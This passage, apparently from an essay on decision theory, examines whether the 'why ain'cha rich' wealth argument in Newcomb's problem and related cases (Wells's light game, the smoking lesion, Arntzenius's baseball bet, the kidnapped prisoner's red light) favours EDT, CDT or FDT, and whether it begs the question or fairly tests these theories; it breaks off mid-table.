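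Wells also discusses a game in which you may look inside the opaque box for free before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor has forecast only whether you will take one box or two. A follower of EDT pays, because she knows that she would take both boxes once she had looked. With a 90% accurate predictor she would pay up to $799,000, and at any lower fee she still ends up richer than a follower of CDT. But the richest people are those who look and then take one box whatever they see. Wells calls them insane and attributes their wealth to their opportunities. He doesn't discuss FDT, but its followers would have to be disposed to do the same to be confident of a full box, so he would presumably explain their wealth the same way.

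### A game with equal opportunities

Wells thinks that wealth is sometimes relevant. Suppose that a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. People who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and people who pay for it lose $2,000. Everyone has the same chance of getting the cheque, so the people who pay do worse only because they choose badly.

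He then modifies the game so that EDT and CDT recommend different choices. After the coin toss determines what is in the box, a predictor forecasts whether you will buy it or take it for free. If the box holds the cheque and she expects you to take it for free, she turns a light on. If it holds the invoice and she expects you to buy, she turns the light off. Otherwise she tosses a second coin to decide whether the light is on. You may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it. If the predictor is always right, people who look at the light get the following results on average.

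| | Light on | Light off | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the box | $3,000 (a quarter of buyers) | −$3,667 (three quarters) | −$2,000 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 (three quarters of takers) | −$4,000 (a quarter) | $1,000 |

Whether the light is on or off, a follower of EDT who sees it compares the two figures in that column and buys. Wells's appendix shows that she would also do this with a 99% accurate predictor. Before she looks, however, she wants to take the box for free, because buying costs $3,000 and has no connection with which way the coin landed. She can see that looking will lead her to buy, so she pays the $2,000 to avoid the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000.

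Wells concludes that this wealth argument is sound, because here the causal decision theorist is richer even though nobody had a better chance of getting the cheque. A defender of EDT might say that its followers lose money only because they can't bind themselves in advance to take the box for free. Wells answers that CDT's followers can't bind themselves either, so this inability can't explain why EDT's followers do worse.

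Ahmed replied to Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He denies that Wells described a decision problem in which followers of EDT do worse. He says the example can give rise to four different problems, and that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in all four.

The two players' situations do differ when they decide whether to pay the fee. Paying is worth −$1,000 to either of them. Declining is worth −$2,000 to the follower of EDT, who knows that she would go on to buy the box, and $1,000 to the follower of CDT, who knows that she wouldn't. If a follower of CDT were certain that she would buy after looking, she would pay too. A critic could blame the follower of EDT for her situation, because her own later choice makes declining so costly, but a one-boxer makes much the same complaint about a two-boxer's empty box. Wells can accept the complaint against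 the follower of EDT and reject it against the two-boxer only because the later purchase is an effect of the player's choices and the empty box is not.

In this game, no output of your decision function makes the cheque more likely, so FDT tells you to look at the light and take the box for free whatever you see. Its followers gain $1,000 on average, as CDT's do. They avoid the fee that EDT's followers pay because they choose how to respond to the light by the average payoff over the whole game. Wells's case may therefore count against EDT, but it does not show FDT's followers ending up poorer than CDT's when both have equal opportunities.

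### Wealth and wealth creation

Gallow uses a dialogue between Erica, the one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer, to explore whether a causal decision theorist thinks riches are ever connected to rationality, if they are not a sign of it in Newcomb's problem. Chloe first tries to equalise opportunities by comparing how two ways of choosing would do over a long run in which the box is full equally often for both.

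But one-boxers and two-boxers could have equal opportunities only if the predictor did no better than chance. Suppose each group of 100 choosers got 50 full boxes. Two-boxers would average $501,000 and one-boxers $500,000, but the predictor would have been right about only 100 of the 200 people. Erica raises a similar objection, and Chloe eventually agrees that it makes little sense to judge predictable people by how they would do if they were unpredictable.

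Chloe then proposes to leave the opportunities unequal and to measure something else. Riches can come to you unbidden, or your choice can bring them about, and she thinks that only the second kind is a sign of rationality. An heir may be much richer than a good investor without having invested well. To judge the heir's investments, you ask what the fortune would have been had he invested differently. Chloe measures the wealth that an act *A* creates, compared with the alternative, as

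$$W(A)=\sum_K P(K\mid A)\,\bigl[V(A,K)-V(\text{not-}A,K)\bigr]$$

Each *K* is a way things might be that you can't causally affect, such as the box being full, and *V* is the money you would leave with. The probabilities are those you would have after learning that you had chosen *A*. In a choice between two acts, Chloe says you should choose the one that creates more wealth, or destroys less. Gallow's own formula measures the loss, so it gives the same quantity with the opposite sign.

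For the 200 choosers, the measure gives

$$W(\text{both boxes})=0.01\times\$1{,}000+0.99\times\$1{,}000=\$1{,}000$$

$$W(\text{one box})=0.99\times(-\$1{,}000)+0.01\times(-\$1{,}000)=-\$1{,}000$$

The one-boxers were offered $99,100,000 in total and left $100,000 of it behind, while the two-boxers were offered $1,100,000 and took all of it.

Erica asks why she can't measure earnings by how much her fortune grew. On that measure she earned $1,000,000 and Chloe earned $1,000. Chloe replies with a case where the predictor pays the million into the one-boxer's bank account the day before, without telling her. The one-boxer's fortune then doesn't grow when she leaves the $1,000, while a two-boxer's still grows by $1,000. Erica agrees that this is the same game in all relevant respects, so when the money arrives shouldn't affect who earned what. Chloe's measure avoids the problem by comparing what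 you have with what you would have had if you had chosen otherwise.

The measure has less appealing results in another of Gallow's games, in which you may take one of two envelopes. Y contains $20. X contains $100 if a 90% accurate predictor expected you to take Y, and nothing if she expected you to take X. People who take X average $10 but would have got $20 by taking Y, so taking X destroys $10. People who take Y get $20 but would have averaged $90 by taking X, so taking Y destroys $70. Chloe therefore takes X and expects to leave with half as much as someone who takes Y.

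Erica calls Chloe's choice of X silly, and it is harder to defend than two-boxing. A two-boxer can say that she did better than she would have done by taking one box, whatever was in it. Someone who takes X will usually find it empty and know that Y would have given her $20 more. Chloe can only say that a person who took Y would usually have had more to regret. FDT's followers take Y because they compare $20 with $10. They end up richer than Chloe, although they expect that X would have given them more, since it probably holds $100 when they choose Y. Still, the case gives the wealth argument some force against Gallow's theory that it doesn't have against two-boxing, because Chloe usually leaves with less than she would have got from Y. Other versions of CDT need not agree with Chloe about X.

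In Newcomb's problem, the measure depends on what you hold fixed when you imagine the alternative. Chloe holds fixed what is in the box. Under FDT, you instead let the forecast vary with the choice, so a one-boxer compares her average of $990,000 with the $11,000 she would have averaged by taking both boxes. By that comparison, her choice created $979,000. The inheritance example doesn't show which figure is right, because nobody thinks the heir's father left him money because of how he would later invest it, whereas the predictor filled the box because she expected the one-boxer to take only that box.

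### Who gets the credit for a full box?

Near the end of the dialogue, Erica says that she lost the thousand to get the million. Chloe points out that the predictor could have made every forecast before the first round, in which case all the money Erica would ever find was already there. Erica concedes that leaving the thousands behind didn't cause the millions to be there. She still claims credit for them because, she says, leaving the thousands behind is evidence that the millions are there.

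That is a weak ground for credit. Hearing that a stranger in Wells's first game took one box may be evidence that she has blue eyes and a full box, but she deserves no credit for either. FDT gives Erica a stronger claim to credit. The predictor worked out what her decision procedure would do and filled the box because of the answer. If the procedure had given a different answer, the box would probably have been empty. On this view, a full box differs from blue eyes because how Erica chooses explains why her box is full.

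Yudkowsky makes a similar point in reply to Joyce in his post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. You might reasonably envy someone's genes if a predictor rewarded genes, but Yudkowsky thinks you should never envy someone a mere choice, because you can make the same choice yourself. If Rachel envies Irene, he says, she should do what Irene does. He also warns against describing good choices as an unfair head start. People who don't jump off cliffs do better than people who do, but it would be absurd to say they had a prior advantage because they were the type not to jump.

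The cliff is a poor comparison in one respect, since jumping causes the injuries. Rachel can say that if her account is already empty, refusing the $1,000 would leave her with nothing, so she can copy Irene's choice without getting Irene's options. This reply is harder to defend when Rachel doesn't yet know what she will do. The psychologist predicts what people finally choose, so his accuracy covers people who change their minds at the last moment. If 100 people like Rachel decided to refuse after reading Yudkowsky's post, and the psychologist was 99% accurate about such people, about 99 of them would have the million. Rachel will answer that those 99 had the million before they read the post, and so did nothing to get it. That answer relies on the view that only an act's effects can count in its favour.

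Ahmed also challenges the defense that two-boxers had no opportunity to get a million, using a kind of example due to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones is about to vote for a certain candidate. A neuroscientist wants him to do so and is ready to interfere with his brain, but she foresees that he will vote that way on his own, so she does nothing. Many philosophers say that Jones had no opportunity to vote differently, since she would have foreseen that too and stopped him. According to Ahmed, anyone who says this can't also use the no-opportunity defense of two-boxing. Saying that Jones would have been stopped lets the neuroscientist's forecast vary with his vote. If we let the forecast in Newcomb's problem vary with the choice in the same way, two-boxers did have an opportunity to get the million and passed it up. A causal decision theorist can avoid this by holding both forecasts fixed,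 but she must then say that Jones was free to vote for the other candidate, because the neuroscientist had already decided to leave him alone.

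## Does the wealth argument beg the question?

Critics say the wealth argument begs the question, meaning that it uses a premise an opponent has no reason to accept unless she already accepts the conclusion. Whether two-boxers ever had a chance at the million depends on whether you hold the predictor's forecast fixed when you imagine them choosing differently. According to the critics, defenders of the argument assume from the start that the forecast should not be held fixed.

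Begging the question is a worse fault than failing to persuade. The premises of a valid argument guarantee its conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. If that were enough, every valid argument would beg the question against everyone who disagreed with its conclusion. An argument begs the question when the opponent has no independent reason to accept its premises. Suppose a mayor insists that a bridge is safe. An engineer begs the question if he says only that the bridge is unsafe because it is dangerous to drive across, but not if he shows her a photograph of a snapped cable, even if the mayor stubbornly calls the photograph a fake. Whether an argument begs the question also depends on who the opponent is, since an argument from scripture may beg the question against an atheist but not against a believer.

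The disputed premise of the wealth argument is that a theory is better if its followers foreseeably get more utility. This premise doesn't mention FDT or one-boxing, and a causal decision theorist has some reason to accept it. Good choosers usually do better than bad ones, and Wells, who defends two-boxing, relies on that connection in his own argument against EDT. Even Schwarz, another two-boxer, admits that the statistics in Newcomb's problem have some intuitive pull. So the premise doesn't beg the question as worded. But nobody on either side thinks it is true as worded, and the question-begging arises when people try to repair it.

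### Who faced the same choice?

Schwarz imagines a dinner for decision theorists to show why the premise needs repair. Guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT endorsers foreseeably eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT. He concludes that the relative success of different theories' followers matters only if they all face the same choice.

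But whether two people face the same choice depends on which details count. The dinner guests all face the same choice if we describe it as what to order from the menu in front of them, but they face two different choices if we also mention what is on the menus. Schwarz finds that the parties to the debate disagree about which details count.

Ahmed, whose book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* Schwarz is reviewing, groups choosers by the information they have when they choose. In Newcomb's problem nobody can see into the opaque box, so he puts everyone in one group, and the one-boxers in it are far richer. In the transparent version, people who see a million have different information from people who see an empty box, so he puts them in separate groups. Within each group, those who take both boxes are $1,000 ahead.

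Schwarz groups choosers by all the relevant facts outside their control. The contents of the opaque box are outside your control whether or not you can see them, so he puts people with full boxes and people with empty ones in separate groups in both versions.

Defenders of FDT group people more broadly than either, treating someone who sees a million and someone who sees an empty box as facing the same problem. Schwarz says he isn't sure what their general rule is. The natural candidate is that two people face the same choice if they are alike in everything that doesn't depend on their decision functions. Under this rule, Scots and the English face different choices when the predictor goes by nationality, as do people with and without the smoking lesion. But people who see a full box and people who see an empty one face the same choice when the predictor has a model of the chooser.

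With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the three ways of sorting give these results.

| People face the same choice if they share | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb problem |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant facts outside their control (Schwarz) | Two-boxers ahead by $1,000 | Two-boxers ahead by $1,000 |
| The same information (Ahmed) | One-boxers ahead by $979,000 | Two-boxers ahead by $1,000 |
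| All facts that don't depend on their decision functions (FDT) | One-boxers ahead by $979,000 | One-boxers ahead by $979,010 |

The last figure is $10 higher than the one beside it because, in the transparent version, the 1% of one-boxers who see that the larger box is empty take the $1,000 instead. One-boxers therefore average $990,010, while two-boxers average $11,000.

The rows match the recommendations of CDT, EDT and FDT exactly. Everyone could accept that people face the same choice if their situations differ only in what they choose and in whatever their choices make a difference to. But they would still disagree about whether choosing one box makes a difference to what the predictor put in it, which was the original dispute.

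### Why each theory wins its own contest

The match between the table and the theories isn't a coincidence, and a pair of formulas shows why. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write *K* for the things your act can't causally affect, as in the formula for wealth creation. In Newcomb's problem, your act and *K* together settle what you get, so their formulas for EDT and CDT reduce to

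$$\mathrm{EDT}(A)=\sum_K P(K\mid A)\,U(A,K)$$

$$\mathrm{CDT}(A)=\sum_K P(K)\,U(A,K)$$

EDT weights each possibility by how likely it is given that you perform the act, while CDT uses the same weights for every act. Isaacs and Levinstein say that FDT's formula looks like CDT's, except that *K* includes only what the output of your decision procedure doesn't influence. A good forecast of your choice is part of *K* for CDT but not for FDT.

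Now suppose you have a crowd's bank statements instead of probabilities. If you average the winnings of everyone who performed act *A*, you weight each *K* by its frequency among those people. This is EDT's formula with frequencies in place of probabilities. If you instead weight each *K* by its frequency in the whole crowd, you get CDT's formula. Half of the 200 choosers described earlier had a full opaque box, so this method gives $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. A defender of FDT would use whole-crowd frequencies only for factors such as nationality, and would let the contents of the box vary with the choice.

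Everyone can agree on how much money each agent has, but ranking acts by those amounts requires a method of averaging, and each method is one of the competing theories applied to a group of agents. A ranking therefore cannot independently support the theory its method comes from.

The plain average involves no adjustments, but it isn't neutral, because it ranks first-class passengers above economy passengers and patients at the hospital with milder cases above patients at the hospital with serious ones. Defenders of EDT, FDT and CDT all distrust it in such cases. A defender of EDT can say that she adjusts only for what the chooser knows, such as the chooser's bank balance or health. That rule is principled, but she needs a reason for not adjusting for anything else.

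### Neither side has a neutral defence

Ahmed knows that two-boxers do better if you imagine endless repetitions in which the contents of the opaque box stay the same. He complains that causal decision theorists have no non-question-begging reason to single out this comparison. Schwarz agrees and admits that he has no such reason, but he says that Ahmed has none for his own way of sorting cases, and neither do defenders of FDT. Schwarz concludes that arguments from wealth "always beg the question" in debates between decision theories.

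Ahmed says that causal decision theorists "just intuit" that it matters how things would be if you acted otherwise, and that they cling to this despite overwhelming evidence that people who ignore such considerations do better. Schwarz replies that evidential decision theorists likewise just intuit that it matters how things will be if you do act otherwise, and that they cling to this even though it loses them a guaranteed $1,000.

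Schwarz had taken the same position on FDT three years earlier. In the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*, he suggests testing theories by how well their followers do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face those problems. CDT generally beats FDT on this test when both kinds of agent are selfish. He adds that he can't prove his test is better than one that measures average success across a population.

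One might defend Ahmed's sorting without simply endorsing EDT by appealing to the premise that rational choice depends on what you know, but a causal decision theorist can accept that premise too. The defence is that we don't blame people for ignoring facts they had no access to, so it seems unfair to sort choosers by what was hidden from them. The causal decision theorist replies that you know enough to see that two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever the box contains. She sorts people by what was in their boxes to record that fact, not to blame them for not knowing the contents.

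Weatherson's argument shows that Ahmed's rule is also hard to apply consistently. Ahmed dismissed Wells's game with the light because, he argued, followers of EDT and CDT expect to make different choices later, so they don't face the same problem when they decide whether to look. Weatherson answers that their beliefs also differ in Newcomb's problem. Someone who knows she follows CDT thinks her opaque box is almost certainly empty, while someone who knows she follows EDT thinks hers is almost certainly full. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the wealth argument fails in Newcomb's problem, the case it was designed for. Ahmed could reply that "information" means only what the experimenters tell you, not your beliefs about your own choices. Newcomb's problem would then be a fair comparison, but so would Wells's game, which counts against EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein side with Ahmed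 about Wells's game, so the point remains disputed.

The argument about what people know doesn't support FDT's broader sorting, because in the transparent problem that sorting groups together people who know different things. To justify this, a defender of FDT has to say that what you see in the box can depend on your decision function, and a critic will accept that only if she already accepts much of FDT.

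### A dispute about "expected utility"

MacAskill makes the charge differently in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He says Yudkowsky and Soares are "simply begging the question" when they claim that FDT appears superior to its rivals in the classic problems. Causal decision theorists think that two-boxing in Newcomb's problem gets you exactly $1,000 more in expected utility than one-boxing. The two theories calculate expected utility differently, so each comes out best by its own calculation. If the claim that FDT's followers get more expected utility relies on FDT's formula, it gives a causal decision theorist no reason to change her mind.

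Isaacs and Levinstein likewise observe that any sensible decision theory is optimal by its own standard of optimality. They think criticism should start there, and that the strongest argument against a theory makes its standard look foolish.

MacAskill's objection is correct about expected utility, but Yudkowsky and Soares also talk about average winnings when people face a problem repeatedly. You can count those winnings without deciding what expected utility is. A causal decision theorist who watched 10,000 rounds of Newcomb's problem would report the same totals as everyone else, and she would have predicted them, so she can't say that the wealth argument begs the question by assuming that one-boxers end up richer. She needs Schwarz's point, that you can't work out whose winnings to compare just by counting the money, to show that this version begs the question.

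### Does the two-boxers' reply beg the question too?

Yudkowsky and Soares turn the charge of begging the question against those who reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They agree that a problem can reward irrationality, and imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which tells you to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would get rich if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else, but we wouldn't admire the theory any more for that. We already know that it gives terrible advice in most other situations. Similarly, they say, EDT's failure in the smoking lesion problem gives an independent reason to think it irrational. But when a new theory such as FDT recommends one-boxing, the dispute is about whether one-boxing is rational, so explaining the theory's success by calling one-boxers irrational begs the question.

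The causal decision theorist's reply to the wealth argument begs the question if she uses it to prove that one-boxing is irrational. But she may only want to show that the wealth of one-boxers doesn't refute CDT, and for that she need not convince anyone that they are irrational. She can point out that the gap in wealth follows from the description of the problem, so one-boxers would end up just as rich whether FDT or CDT were true. Since we should expect the gap on either theory, it favours FDT only with a further principle connecting wealth to rationality. FDT's defenders use that principle to attack CDT, so it is up to them to defend it.

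The claim that EDT's failure is independently established is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on how we choose to sort people. Suppose 100 people have the lesion and 100 don't, and 90 in the first group and 10 in the second smoke. The payoffs and cancer rates are the same as before.

| | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 smokers | 90 people, averaging $11,000 | 10 people, averaging $991,000 | $109,000 |
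| 100 non-smokers | 10 people, averaging $10,000 | 90 people, averaging $990,000 | $892,000 |

Without adjusting for the lesion, non-smokers are $783,000 better off on average. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless say that the agent who smokes does best, because they hold the lesion fixed. Smokers are $1,000 ahead both among agents with the lesion and among agents without it. Causal decision theorists make the same adjustment for the contents of the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares accept it for the lesion but reject it for the box because, they argue, a forecast depends on your decision function and a lesion doesn't. That may be a good distinction, but it is the central idea of FDT, and their judgment about who does best already depends on it.

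Comparing followers of theories, instead of smokers and non-smokers, doesn't remove the need to adjust for the lesion. If the lesion is equally common among the followers of every theory, FDT's followers come out $1,000 ahead of EDT's followers who abstain. But suppose the lesion also attracts people to FDT, perhaps because people with the lesion love smoking and like a theory that permits it. FDT's followers would then die of cancer more often than EDT's. FDT's defenders would reasonably deny that this counted against the theory, and would explain why by comparing people with the same lesion status.

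### Does the argument prove too much?

Another way to test the wealth argument is to check whether its reasoning also leads to conclusions that its proponents reject. In 2008 the philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised a case where it seems to lead defenders of EDT to such a conclusion. You must bet on either the Yankees or the Red Sox, two baseball teams, and the Yankees win 90% of the games between them. Schwarz gives the payoffs, which can be used to calculate the averages.

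| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win or lose. If she says you will win, EDT recommends the Red Sox, because a winning bet pays $2 on them and only $1 on the Yankees. If she says you will lose, EDT again recommends the Red Sox, because a losing bet loses $1 on them and $2 on the Yankees. Followers of EDT therefore always bet on the Red Sox and lose an average of 70 cents a game. According to Arntzenius, CDT recommends the Yankees whatever the predictor says, because your bet doesn't affect who wins, and its followers gain an average of 70 cents a game. Your decision function doesn't affect the game either, so the reasoning behind FDT also favours the Yankees.

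Ahmed replies that followers of EDT don't foreseeably do worse, because what is foreseeable depends on the evidence you have when you choose. Once you know that you will win, you can foresee getting $2 from betting on the Red Sox and $1 from betting on the Yankees. He says much the same about the transparent Newcomb problem. If you can see that the larger box is empty, a million dollars is not a foreseeable result of anything you might do.

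Schwarz accepts that EDT's followers don't foreseeably do worse in this sense, but asks why this sense matters. Judging a theory by the returns you can expect at the moment of choice, given your evidence and given that you perform the act, amounts to judging it by whether it agrees with EDT. The original argument seemed to rely only on the fact that one-boxers are rich and two-boxers are poor. But if facts like that are enough to support a theory, then the causal decision theorists who get rich betting on baseball support CDT.

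This seems right as a criticism of Ahmed, but Arntzenius's example has problems too. Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, call it subtly incoherent. Suppose someone would back the Yankees on hearing that she will win and the Red Sox on hearing that she will lose. If the Red Sox are going to win the game, the predictor can't truthfully give her either message, because her bet would make it false. CDT can lead to this pattern. If you are sure that you will back the Yankees and then hear that you will lose, you should conclude that the Red Sox are going to win, and CDT recommends switching. It recommends the Yankees after both messages only if you started out fairly unsure how you would bet. So the 70 cents a game goes to people who always back the Yankees, and it isn't clear that a self-aware follower of CDT would do that.

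Weatherson's game with the coin and the demon, which also favours a causal theory over EDT, avoids this difficulty because no player receives a message about how her own choice will turn out. It also avoids Ahmed's complaint about Wells, since every player who sees tails has the same beliefs about what she would have done on heads. Weatherson concludes from the game that for almost any two theories, you can find a problem in which the first does better on average and another in which the second does. Showing that one theory does better in a particular problem therefore means little unless you can also show that its rival never does. Defenders of FDT try to meet that demand by claiming that no rival beats it in a fair problem, so their argument depends heavily on what counts as fair.

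### Paying for bad news

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case that counts against EDT and doesn't involve an exotic predictor. Kidnappers secretly toss a fair coin. They will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. While he waits, he goes through two rounds in which a light flashes red or green. The light is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails, and green 90% of the time if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure the light is red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain he will make the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is. Should he pay?

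Paying can't affect the coin, so CDT tells him to keep his dollar. FDT agrees, because his decision procedure has no influence on the coin either. But EDT tells him to pay. If he is someone who pays, the light may be red only because he rigged it in the first round, which makes it a weaker sign of bad news.

Imagine 200 prisoners in John's position, 100 with heads and 100 with tails. If none of them pays, they see red 200 times in total, and 180 of those sightings are by people who will be tortured. If they all pay whenever they see red, they see it 218 times, and 189 of those sightings are by people who will be tortured.

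| | Sightings of red | Sightings by people facing torture | Share | People tortured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 200 | 180 | 90% | 100 |
| Everyone pays | 218 | 189 | 86.7% | 100 |

Isaacs and Levinstein calculate these same probabilities for a version in which the lights also differ in brightness. They add this difference to avoid a dispute about how to reason when two experiences are exactly alike. From John's point of view, paying lowers the probability of torture from 90% to about 86.7%, but the same number of people are tortured. The people who pay only give themselves more bad news, which makes each piece of it weaker evidence of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a company that predicts your migraines to send you some false warnings as well.

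Everyone can foresee that people who don't pay will do better than those who do. Isaacs and Levinstein adapt Ahmed and Price's argument against CDT, line by line, into an argument against EDT. They conclude that the wealth argument counts against EDT by the standards of EDT's own defenders.

A stubborn follower of EDT could reply that the right comparison is between moments of seeing red, since those are the moments when someone has John's information, and a smaller share of the payers' moments lead to torture. Isaacs and Levinstein find it plainly irrational to lower that share by creating extra sightings of red, and it is hard to disagree. Their case suggests that Schwarz is a little too pessimistic. Even if a way of sorting people has no neutral proof, we can still learn something about it from cases where it gives results that nearly everyone finds absurd. A defender of FDT can use this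 kind of criticism against EDT. To use it against CDT, she needs a case in which holding fixed the facts outside your control looks as foolish as paying for a red light. Newcomb's problem isn't one, because many people who think hard about it still want to take both boxes.

### An aim that both sides share

The best case that the wealth argument doesn't beg the question starts from a premise its opponents already accept, that decision theory is about how to achieve your aims, whatever they are. Two-boxers and one-boxers both want money, so it is natural to test a decision theory by whether its followers get it.

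Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, develops this idea into a method. He compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing medicines, who wants to know whether a drug works and doesn't reject it because its recipe violates first principles. Greene thinks we should judge decision theories by their results in the same way, using thought experiments in place of clinical trials. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name "heads" or "tails", with a prize if a partner in another room gave the same answer. On the standard analysis, players should pick at random and will match half the time. In practice, a large majority say "heads", so they match much more often. Schelling thought a rule that succeeds in this way is rational, however people justify it.

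Schelling's game doesn't favour either side of the dispute about Newcomb's problem, since a causal decision theorist who expects most people to say "heads" will say it too. Greene's comparison with medicine is more useful. An experiment's independent variable is whatever the experimenter changes to see what happens. Greene argues that the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what this variable should be.

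Suppose you test acts by assigning people at random to take one box or both, after the predictor has filled the boxes and in a way she couldn't foresee. Full boxes are then equally common in the two groups, and those who take both average $1,000 more. Now suppose you test theories by assigning people to follow FDT or CDT before the predictor studies them. Nationalities, lesions and eye colours are equally common in the two groups, so they can't explain the result. With a 99% accurate predictor who models the people she studies, FDT's followers average $990,000 and CDT's average $11,000.

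The second experiment relies only on ordinary causation, not on EDT's conditional probabilities or FDT's subjunctive dependence. The assigned theory causes the forecast, and the forecast causes the box to be full or empty. A causal decision theorist therefore has to accept the result by her own standards. If the argument concludes only that being a follower of FDT when the predictor comes to study you would make you richer, it doesn't beg the question against anyone. Schwarz's verdict that arguments from wealth always beg the question is thus too sweeping.

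That conclusion is weaker than the one Yudkowsky and Soares want. It also doesn't single out FDT, since any theory that reliably led people to take one box would do as well in the experiment. Greene lists several older proposals that put success first, including those of the philosophers David Gauthier and Christopher Meacham. To get from the experiment to the claim that one-boxing is rational, you need the premise that an act is rational if it comes from the theory that would be most profitable to have. Causal decision theorists reject that premise. They can use the experiment on theories to judge what kind of agent to become and still use the experiment on acts to judge what to do.

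Meacham offers a more cautious principle, which Greene quotes with approval: if we expect one theory's followers generally to be richer than another's, this is a prima facie reason to favour the first theory. Other considerations can defeat a prima facie reason, so a causal decision theorist could accept this principle without giving up CDT. She would then have to explain why one-boxers are richer, and her explanation is that the predictor gave them better boxes. Whether this explanation defeats the reason depends on whether one-boxers deserve credit for their full boxes, and the two sides still disagree about that.

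Wanting money doesn't settle the matter either, because a two-boxer wants it as much as anyone. She may wish she had been following FDT last week, but the boxes were filled while she was following CDT. If she now asks which choice will get her more of what she wants, a causal decision theorist will compare the choices with the contents of the boxes held fixed, while a defender of FDT will let the contents vary with her choice.

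## Is Newcomb's problem a fair test?

No decision theory can do best in every problem, because someone can always punish its followers. Besides the mind reader who pays people for following EDT, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one who pays $1,000,000 to people who she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. FDT's followers miss out on the money in both cases, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this is evidence about which theory is better for making decisions. They claim only that FDT appears to do best in fair problems. To support the wealth argument, they need an account of fairness that counts Newcomb's problem as fair and the two mind readers' problems as unfair, without presupposing FDT.

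### Paying for a theory and paying for an act

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish Newcomb's predictor from one who rewards people for following alphabetical decision theory. Newcomb's predictor responds only to what you will decide, however you reach that decision. We can check this by letting followers of alphabetical decision theory play. If the options are called "both" and "one", they take both boxes and average $11,000, as followers of CDT do. If we rename one-boxing "abstaining", they take one box and average $990,000, as followers of FDT do.

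Yudkowsky and Soares add that you might not be able to choose which decision procedure you implement, but that it is much harder to argue that you can't choose what you do. You only need to take one box predictably to get the million.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still complain about the predictor. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), which presents a forerunner of FDT, describes causal decision theorists as comparing Newcomb's predictor to a superintelligence that rewards people for believing that the sky is green. The comparison looks unfair to one-boxers because a belief isn't an act, but we can replace the belief with an act. Suppose a predictor puts $1,000,000 in your bank account tonight if she expects you to burn a $100 note tomorrow. She rewards an act and doesn't care why you perform it, so her game is as fair as Newcomb's problem. Under FDT you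 should burn the note, but under CDT you should keep it, because by tomorrow the million is either in your account or it isn't.

A problem can therefore be fair in the intended sense and still reward an act that causal decision theorists consider irrational. If Newcomb's problem is fair, the predictor isn't prejudiced against people who hold a particular theory. Gibbard and Harper never needed to claim she was, because they thought one-boxing itself was irrational.

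### What the definition says

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if "the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand" and the agent's beliefs are accurate. They present this definition as informal, and most of its parts need some interpretation.

The condition about beliefs is the easiest to defend. Suppose you are told that the predictor is 99% accurate, but she actually fills the box by tossing a coin. One-boxers then average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000. FDT's followers earn less on average, but only because someone misinformed them.

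Taken literally, the word "only" would make every gamble unfair, since the outcome of a bet on a coin depends on the coin. It would also exclude Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, whose occasional mistakes affect what you get. A natural repair is to require that your behaviour settles your average winnings. A problem is then fair if some function *V* gives the average winnings from each policy, and the same function applies to every agent. In Newcomb's problem,

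$$V(\text{one box})=\$990{,}000,\qquad V(\text{both boxes})=\$11{,}000$$

With this repair, part of what FDT's defenders want to say becomes trivially true. A theory that always picks the policy with the highest *V* can't be beaten on average, and FDT picks that policy in any problem where its calculations agree with *V*.

"Behavior" has to include what you would have done in situations you never reach. If the driver leaves a hitchhiker in the desert, she loses $1,000,000 because of what she would have done in the city. The version of the paper that Schwarz refereed, which he quotes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, made this explicit with the phrase "actual and counterfactual behavior".

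Newcomb's problem passes the repaired test only if the predictor is equally accurate about everyone who makes the same choice. Suppose she is right about 99% of people who one-box on principle but only 60% of people who do it on a whim. The first group averages $990,000 and the second $600,000, even though both made the same choice. Yudkowsky and Soares say that your reasons for taking one box don't matter to her "so long as you one-box predictably", but how predictable you are depends on how you decide. A real psychologist would probably find some people's reasoning easier to anticipate than others', which would make the problem only roughly fair.

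The hardest phrase to interpret is "the dilemma at hand". Yudkowsky and Soares need it to exclude the mind reader who pays you for what you would do in Newcomb's problem, since that is a different problem from the one you are in. But someone in the transparent Newcomb problem who finds the larger box empty gets only $1,000 because of what the predictor thought she would do if she saw it full. If seeing a full box and seeing an empty one are different problems, she too loses money because of her behaviour in another problem, so the transparent version is unfair. If they are parts of one problem, it is unclear why we can't treat the mind reader's offer and Newcomb's problem the same way.

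Suppose you will play Newcomb's problem, and a mind reader will separately pay you $1,000,000 if she expects you to take both boxes. She and the predictor are each 99% accurate.

| | From the boxes | From the mind reader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
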